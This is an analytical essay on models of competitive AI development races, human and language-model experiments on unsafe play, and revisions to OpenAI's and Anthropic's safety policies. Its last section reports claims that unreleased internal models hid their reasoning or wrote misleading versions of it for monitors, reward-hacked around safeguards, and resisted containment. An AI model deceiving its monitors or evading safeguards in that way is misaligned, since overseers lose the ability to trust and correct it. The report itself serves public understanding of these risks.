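Competition is more dangerous than usual when haste can cause a disaster that hurts both winners and losers. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such races to work out what a developer loses by being careful, and whether it would ever be careful despite that loss. The models reach different conclusions mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what a rival will do next.

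Most later models extend or respond to the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, an Oxford paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

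A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### Why a narrow lead means less safety

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will therefore cut corners and overtake whenever

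*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

To stay in front, the leader has to limit its safety to Δ/*e*, though it can be completely safe if its lead is larger than *e*. With maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent for a lead of 0.2 and 50 per cent for a lead of 0.5. The leader may much prefer to be careful, but any extra care would let an even less careful team win.

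Lower enmity directly raises the level of safety a leader can sustain. At *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.4, double the level at maximum enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) showed that sharing the prize works in the same way. If every firm pledges half of any winnings to causes that the firms value 60 per cent as highly as their own profits, then by the paper's formula maximum enmity acts like an enmity of 0.625, and a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.32.

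The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* = 1.5, so ability can shift a team's score by up to 1.5 and cutting corners by up to 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 52 per cent |
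| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70 per cent | 75 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 30 per cent |

When every team's capability is known, extra teams make the race more dangerous by narrowing the lead. The gap between the best team and the runner-up averages 0.5 with two teams and 0.25 with five. The exception is when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

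Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that information about the teams' progress adds to the danger. A team that knows neither its own progress nor its rivals' improves its odds of winning only slightly by cutting safety a little. When two teams know they are nearly level, a small cut can decide the race, so each has a strong reason to make it.

This result relies on the higher score always winning, however small the lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) allows for luck, so that a small lead only improves a team's chances. In its model, teams race harder when they discover they are close and relax when they discover they are far apart. The less a small lead counts, the more the relaxing effect dominates, and public knowledge can become safer than private knowledge. The model also lets the losing teams' systems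 cause harm. This raises the risk, partly because the losers tend to be the teams that cut the most corners and because each team is tempted to leave precautions to the others.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, giving each firm more resources can make AI safer when there are few competitors, because the firms can then put more into both safety and speed. The model therefore does not imply that governments should restrict firms' resources.

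### Pacing and racing

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so none can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, choosing any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm exceeds it, both face a hazard, meaning a chance per period of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

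A firm's profits grow at rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival does. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves to keep level with safety, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but nobody runs any risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth. A constant hazard lowers the value of future profits exactly as much as an equal cut in their growth rate would, so both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing when

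effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The real hazard may rise as the firms move further beyond safety, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective" hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the dividing line is a hazard of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 per period. If the firms discount future profits at 25 per cent per period, pacing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or about 6.7 times a firm's current profits. Racing is worth about 5.9 times current profits at a hazard of 0.12, and 10 times at a hazard of 0.05.

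This shows only which of two joint arrangements the firms would prefer. Whether they end up pacing depends on the equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own. Consider a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the firm slows to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, and the rival keeps eroding its profits as before. If the firm is ahead, slowing does make it safer, because only the more advanced firm's capability creates risk, but this lasts only until the rival catches up. Slowing down against such a rival is worthwhile only if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.15 in the example.

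| Effective hazard per period | What both firms would prefer | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing | Racing |
| Between 0.10 and 0.15 | Pacing | Either pacing or racing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing | Pacing |

(The table assumes that both firms start level with the safety threshold and base their decisions only on the current state of the race.)

In the middle range, firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a different set of numbers, in which a leader tries pacing against a rival that never slows down. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced. Pacing earns only about 1.5 per cent less, but that is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit.

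Pacing can also fail when the hazard is high if the firms start too far beyond the safety threshold. Waiting for safety to catch up would then take so long that the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the risk.

This model gives the race objection less support than Armstrong's does, because profit-seeking firms can restrain themselves without a government, and greater danger makes restraint easier. Faster safety progress also makes restraint easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall from 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.04 and 0.06, at least if the hazard is constant above the threshold. Safety research therefore also reduces how much growth a firm gives up by keeping to a safe pace.

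### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm has been able to see the other's capability immediately, but real companies build models internally and release them later. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*. A new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only *L* periods after the firm develops it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap.

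In the example, their formulas imply that pacing can survive a lag of up to about 3.2 periods at a constant hazard of 0.12, and about 9.8 periods at 0.14. A higher hazard allows a longer lag because the disaster would hurt the cheat as well. From 0.15 upwards pacing survives any lag, and below 0.10 no lag is short enough for it to survive. Hidden capabilities therefore matter most where the firms prefer pacing but need the threat of a race to deter each other from cheating. The assumption that an unreleased model creates no risk favours cheating, since a dangerous system could do harm from inside the company.

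Trust matters as well as visibility. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models a harsher race in which a firm that stops can never start again, and its rival may not hear about the stop for some time. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The paper then lets each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

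At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can discourage firms from stopping first. A firm that will learn quickly when its rival stops may decide to wait for that news, and the rival may do the same. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

Armstrong's teams are safer when they don't know who is ahead, because all they can do with that information is cut more or fewer corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms usually need to see each other, because they can then tell whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace and respond to restraint with restraint. In practice, monitoring speed is therefore more useful than publishing a ranking of who is ahead.

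### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan models a critical "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. When they race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. When they follow a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

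Two forces make the racing labs go faster. One is competition for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes before the others. The other is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from a lab's speed that falls on others. A catastrophe at any of the three labs would destroy what they all have at stake, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total.

Gan compares the forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, a month's delay only postpones profits, so a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough. A lab deciding for itself counts a third of the benefit, so it requires three times as much, 0.75 per cent. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, because a lab that waits while its rivals continue is less likely to win. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it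 cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 per cent, 33 times what the common rule requires.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| No hazard externality | 3.1 per cent | about 37 months | 33 per cent |
| No contest | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| Common rule | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

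The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which force is removed first. The table shows that removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first closes 61 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent for the contest. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes will take far bigger risks for the same prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, and the externality accounts for the larger share.

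The race objection is mainly about a developer that holds back alone, and Gan's results for that case are discouraging. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, because they have less to gain from speed with one lab out of contention. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the same restriction would bring if it applied to every lab. By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab would finish about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in a hundred.

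In Gan's model, when one lab shows a little restraint, its rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what each lab would keep anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In both models restraint can spread, but in Gan's the effect is too weak to replace a rule.

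Devoting more computing to safety does not remove the incentive to hurry either. If every lab in Gan's model must devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety instead of 5 per cent, the racing labs also raise their capability research to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limits speed. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to slow the race. In the model, publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the race because no lab could get ahead, but real companies publish late and keep much private.

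All these figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs in the model chose that share. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates how much a common rule would slow it. The calibration fails for a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes the labs choose 50 per cent.

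The common rule is extreme because it almost stops capability research for years. If the rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best version would take 30 months and still leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan also leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way, and assumes the danger ends when the takeoff does. The direction of the results is more credible than their size. Each lab has too little reason to slow down, and a rule for all of them does much more than one lab's restraint.

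### When a shared disaster cancels out

For Fudenberg and Koh, a greater danger makes firms more willing to hold back. A paper first posted in December 2025 reaches the opposite conclusion. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries deciding when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each country *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

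leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Both lines contain the same expected loss from disaster, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Leading is better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose π is 0.8, *I* is 10, *D* is 200 and *V* is 50. The leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each country tries to deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so. Deploying an AGI makes sense in its own right only if it is worth at least 62.5, but the countries start competing to deploy it once it is worth 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling *D* to 400 moves the top of the range up to 112.5 but leaves the bottom at 12.5, so in this model a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring either country.

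The danger can even speed up the race if each country believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. With *D* at 200, getting there first seems to spare it an expected loss of 20, which is twice the cost of deployment. It would want to deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the disaster.

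The cancellation depends on the follower's line, which gives what a country gets if it waits *and its rival deploys anyway*, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. If neither country deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 10. Tan leaves out this possibility, assuming that the race is already under way and the rival will not stop.

The deterrent therefore disappears because of the assumption about the rival, not because the disaster is shared. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster also ends both firms' profits, but the firms can lower the risk by slowing down together, and each can make its pace depend on the other's. In Gan's model, a lab lowers the total risk by slowing down even if its rivals do not respond, because part of the hazard comes from its own research. Tan makes a similar point by comparison with nuclear deterrence. If waiting keeps the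 peace, a country that waits gets about zero instead of a share in the disaster. With the same numbers, the threshold for striking first would be 62.5, and it would rise with *D*.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the market passes a critical size, firms can keep racing to build AGI even when its expected value is negative. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning holds if the firm's withdrawal would change nothing but, like Tan's, it fails if rivals would slow down in response.

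Tan's assumption seems most realistic at the very end of a race, when both sides have a finished system and deployment takes a day. During the years of development before that, rivals can watch each other and respond. Tan partly accepts this, and expects that reliable monitoring will let a leader be careful while its rival is far behind, but that the danger will return in a final sprint. Some leading developers also describe a situation in which rivals could respond. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

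### Where tools and agents fit

None of these models distinguishes tools from agents. They represent how fast and how safely developers work, so a lab in them could be racing to build better protein-prediction software or moving slowly towards a fully autonomous AGI. To apply the models to the choice between tools and agents, we have to decide what autonomy corresponds to in each one.

In Armstrong's model, human review could count as a precaution. A company that drops it raises both its score and the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Tools fit that description where a person's judgement improves the work, as it still seems to in open-ended research, but fit it badly where the person only adds delay, as in high-frequency trading.

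Fudenberg and Koh's model fits well if "capability" means the degree of autonomy a company gives its systems and the safety threshold means the degree the evidence supports. Pacing is then very close to Karnofsky's plan for extending autonomy. A rival's response would stop a company from going faster, provided the hazard is high enough and the rival finds out in time. Customers and competitors can see whether a released product asks for approval before it acts, but they cannot easily see how much freedom a company gives the agents it uses internally.

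Those internal agents are the most direct link between autonomy and speed. Gan's critical period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and by its end the same computing power produces research ten times as fast, because the models help improve their successors. If people had to direct and approve that work, the labs would go more slowly even without a formal speed limit. A tools-only rule inside the labs would therefore work partly as a pacing rule, and a lab that followed it alone would lose about as much ground as one that adopted a pacing rule alone.

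Tan's model suggests that a market made up only of tools would be much less dangerous. The model applies to AGI because the winner is assumed to take everything and a failure to ruin everyone. If instead the loser keeps 40 per cent of the value and a failure causes a loss of only 20, with the other numbers unchanged, deployment is worthwhile in its own right once the technology is worth about 29. Fear of losing to a rival would force deployment only at 62.5, so there is no suicide region. This result is of little help if one competitor is building AGI while the rest sell tools, which is the situation the race objection describes.

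So the models support the objection only if autonomy brings its developer profits that a tool would not, and if part of the risk falls on others. The performance of agents on long tasks makes the profits plausible, though nobody has estimated an α or a hazard for autonomy. The models also assume that developers calculate their best strategy, which real people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a test of whether people in a race respond to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position.

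## How people and companies behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people run imaginary technology companies and compete for small sums of money.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant competed against one stranger. In every round, both chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so nobody could plan for the last one. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

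Each round also paid a few points directly:

| Participant's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development therefore earned more points in every round, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the race, the winner (or both players, if they tied) could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the participant's group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had been unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser always kept their points.

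Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to be related to how they played. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, people in both groups played unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they played.

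Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group only after seeing that people weren't behaving as expected. This group acted unsafely 64 per cent of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for factors such as age and nationality. The adjustment matters because the groups took part months apart and differed in make-up. About 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

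"Falling behind drives unsafe development" is too strong a summary of the results. The finding in the paper's title came from a search for other patterns after the predictions had failed. When both players had just been safe, each step that a player was behind raised their odds of choosing unsafe by about a third, but this effect barely reached significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. Among players who had just been unsafe, the paper's coefficients suggest that those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again.

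The rival's last move was a better predictor. Players who had just been safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe if their rival had been unsafe. But in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the odds ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis gives each pair its own baseline, which is sensible because two reckless people paired by chance will look as if they are provoking each other.

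### What the payoffs reward

The payoffs help to explain why the prediction about risk failed. Suppose that each player is either always safe or always unsafe, that the race lasts its average of nine rounds, and that *r* is the maximum risk. The expected points are then:

- Both safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each
- Both unsafe: (1 − *r*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *r*) each
- One of each: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for the safe player, and (1 − *r*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *r*) for the unsafe one

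If the rival plays safe, a player does best to play safe too when 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *r*), meaning *r* is at least 0.515. If the rival plays unsafe, a player does best to play unsafe too when 68(1 − *r*) is at least 5.4, meaning *r* is at most about 0.921. So mutual unsafe play is the only stable outcome when *r* is below 0.515, and mutual safe play is the only one when *r* is above 0.921. Between those values both outcomes are stable, and a player's best choice depends on what they expect the rival to do.

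The 60 and 90 per cent groups both fall in the middle range, so this simple version of the game gives no strong reason to expect them to behave differently. At 90 per cent, two unsafe players can get stuck expecting 6.8 points each. They could have 59 each if both were safe, but either would drop to 5.4 by becoming safe alone. At 10 per cent, two unsafe players expect 61.2 points each, so they are right to hurry.

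Real players can switch between safe and unsafe moves during the race, which makes always playing safe a much weaker strategy. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player who makes one unsafe move in the first round and then plays safe wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that unsafe move carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected points from 59 to about 99. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed strategies that copy the rival's last move, always playing safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

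At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival. This resembles the conditional pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it works here partly because of a quirk in the rules. A player who copies an unsafe rival stays half a step behind, loses the race, and so avoids the setback. Losing a race to build a dangerous AI would not protect the loser in this way.

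### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game in August with AI models as the players. (Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors.) They compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 per cent |
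| Claude Opus 5 | 33 per cent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 per cent |
| People | 56 per cent |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 per cent |

The averages don't show how differently people and Claude Opus 5 played. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, so it responded to risk much more sharply than people did. People also played in more varied ways. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns and found human players in all 11, but Claude Opus 5 players in only two.

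A model's caution depended heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues told the model how willing each company's executive was to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies ever ask AI systems how fast to go, the wording of the request could matter as much as the state of the race.

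It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. This model was not one of the seven in the table, and stronger models may do better. But a model can make plausible moves without keeping track of who is winning.

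Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is a poor test of Armstrong's claim that races with more competitors can be more dangerous.

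Neither study shows how often a real company would cut corners. Participants stood to lose a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to weigh harm to others. There were no customers, regulators or worried staff. The choices were labelled safe and unsafe, whereas real developers often disagree about which choice is unsafe. Real developers also compete with several rivals at once, some far more influential than others. A formal model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) suggests that unequal influence can reduce unsafe development.

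### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Companies' own policies are better evidence of how they treat rivals, although it is rarely clear from them which motive was decisive. If a company loosens a safeguard it would have kept had its rivals kept theirs, competition is the best explanation. A company would drop a safeguard that was too expensive or difficult whatever its rivals did. It may also drop one because customers dislike it, or because it sincerely believes the safeguard does little good.

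OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, including help with biological and chemical weapons. The second version, issued in April 2025, added a provision about competitors. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

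A rival's behaviour triggers this clause, so competition explains it better than cost or customer demand does. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. It has some merit, because a known willingness to respond can discourage a rival from cheating, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that works only on a rival who would mind being matched. A company that releases a risky system because it thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to care whether OpenAI relaxes its own rules.

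The condition about overall risk is also easier to satisfy than it may seem. Once one freely available model can help people make a poison, a second may add little risk, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards and truthfully report no meaningful increase in risk. The next developer could reason the same way. The promise to stay more protective limits how far this could go, but that limit would depend on the least careful developer.

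The clause allows OpenAI to make an adjustment but does not show that it has made one. In a later document on its legal obligations, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic withdrew a promise, which goes further than adding a clause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

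Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, separating what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do.

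Anthropic (2026) gave reasons other than competition in its announcement. It said that the old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that some of the protections it had planned might be impossible for one company to provide. According to a RAND report, for example, security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

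These difficulties explain why the pledge was about to become a burden, but not why Anthropic dropped it. Under the old policy, the company would stop and wait if it needed a protection that nobody could build yet. Competition, combined with Anthropic's belief that the world is safer with a careful company near the front, made waiting unacceptable. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company with the same rivals but without that belief might have stopped. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the belief influenced the decision, because Anthropic's commercial interests also favored continuing.

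Some observers felt misled. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that the original policy had clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so if it meant the policy to depend on what others did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a company convincingly commits to going slowly, but after this episode the next such promise from any developer will be less convincing.

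Anthropic replaced the general pledge with narrower commitments about what it calls highly capable models:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
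| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing |

The last row follows from what the commitments leave out. The pattern is close to Armstrong's model, in which a leader can be careful only while its lead is wide. Someone who makes the race objection would predict trouble in exactly the situation the commitments do not cover.

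The commitments may also take effect late. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has dramatically accelerated progress, roughly doubling its rate. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet the second test, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Models could therefore be doing much of a laboratory's research before either test was met.

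Some of the record is more encouraging. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the 2023 policy. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse before it was sure that its models required them, and it considered the burden reasonable. Not every revision in 2026 weakened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave its Long Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Restraint can evidently spread between rivals when the burden is manageable, but we can't infer from this what companies will do when restraint would make them lose their position.

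The policy has done little to keep Anthropic's products as tools. Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023, but by 2026 could run code and take long series of actions on their own. The original policy had a threshold for autonomy, based on whether a model could copy itself and adapt without help. In October 2024, the company turned this into a checkpoint that leads to further testing but doesn't automatically require stricter protections. It said it no longer thought that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for the stricter standard, and it may well have been right. Customers who wanted agents could then have them, since the policy's thresholds require safeguards but don't require a person to approve each action.

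### Time for testing

A company in a hurry could also test its models less. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Competition is an obvious explanation, but OpenAI was also moving towards automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. A day of automated testing might find more problems than a month of manual testing, or far fewer, so we learn little from the length of a review unless we also know what it covered.

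In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six, or less if the effective computing power behind the models grew fourfold first. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. The change gave them time to test more thoroughly, but also let a model's abilities grow for longer between assessments.

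Testing can become inadequate even if nobody shortens it. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn whether its models helped people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Pacing is supposed to solve this problem. Competition probably speeds up the arrival of new models somewhat, but a laboratory trial takes months regardless, so even a company with no rivals would have to choose between waiting for the result and going ahead without it.

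### Models kept inside the company

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article of 24 November, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest models, which are unreleased, can be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

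The employees' concerns are partly technical. More capable models are better at reward hacking, even when that means getting around a safeguard. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security.

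The report is good evidence of a serious disagreement inside both companies, but it doesn't show how many employees are on each side. Its two dozen sources are a small part of two large workforces, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The sources' fear about executives is a prediction, though public remarks by senior staff give it some support. For example, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

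Belief in the danger seems the best explanation for withholding these models from the public, because customers would pay for them and a close rival could win those customers by releasing first. It less clearly explains the delayed training, because better security protects the company's investment from competitors as well as protecting the public from a stolen model.

A company that withholds a model from customers loses less than it may appear to, because its own staff can still use it. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from an internal model, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If such models also speed up AI research, a company that declines to sell one loses revenue but does not fall behind in the race, and it keeps its rivals from using the model. These cases are therefore evidence against the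 claim that companies always release whatever they can, but they are much weaker evidence about whether companies will hold back from building more capable systems.

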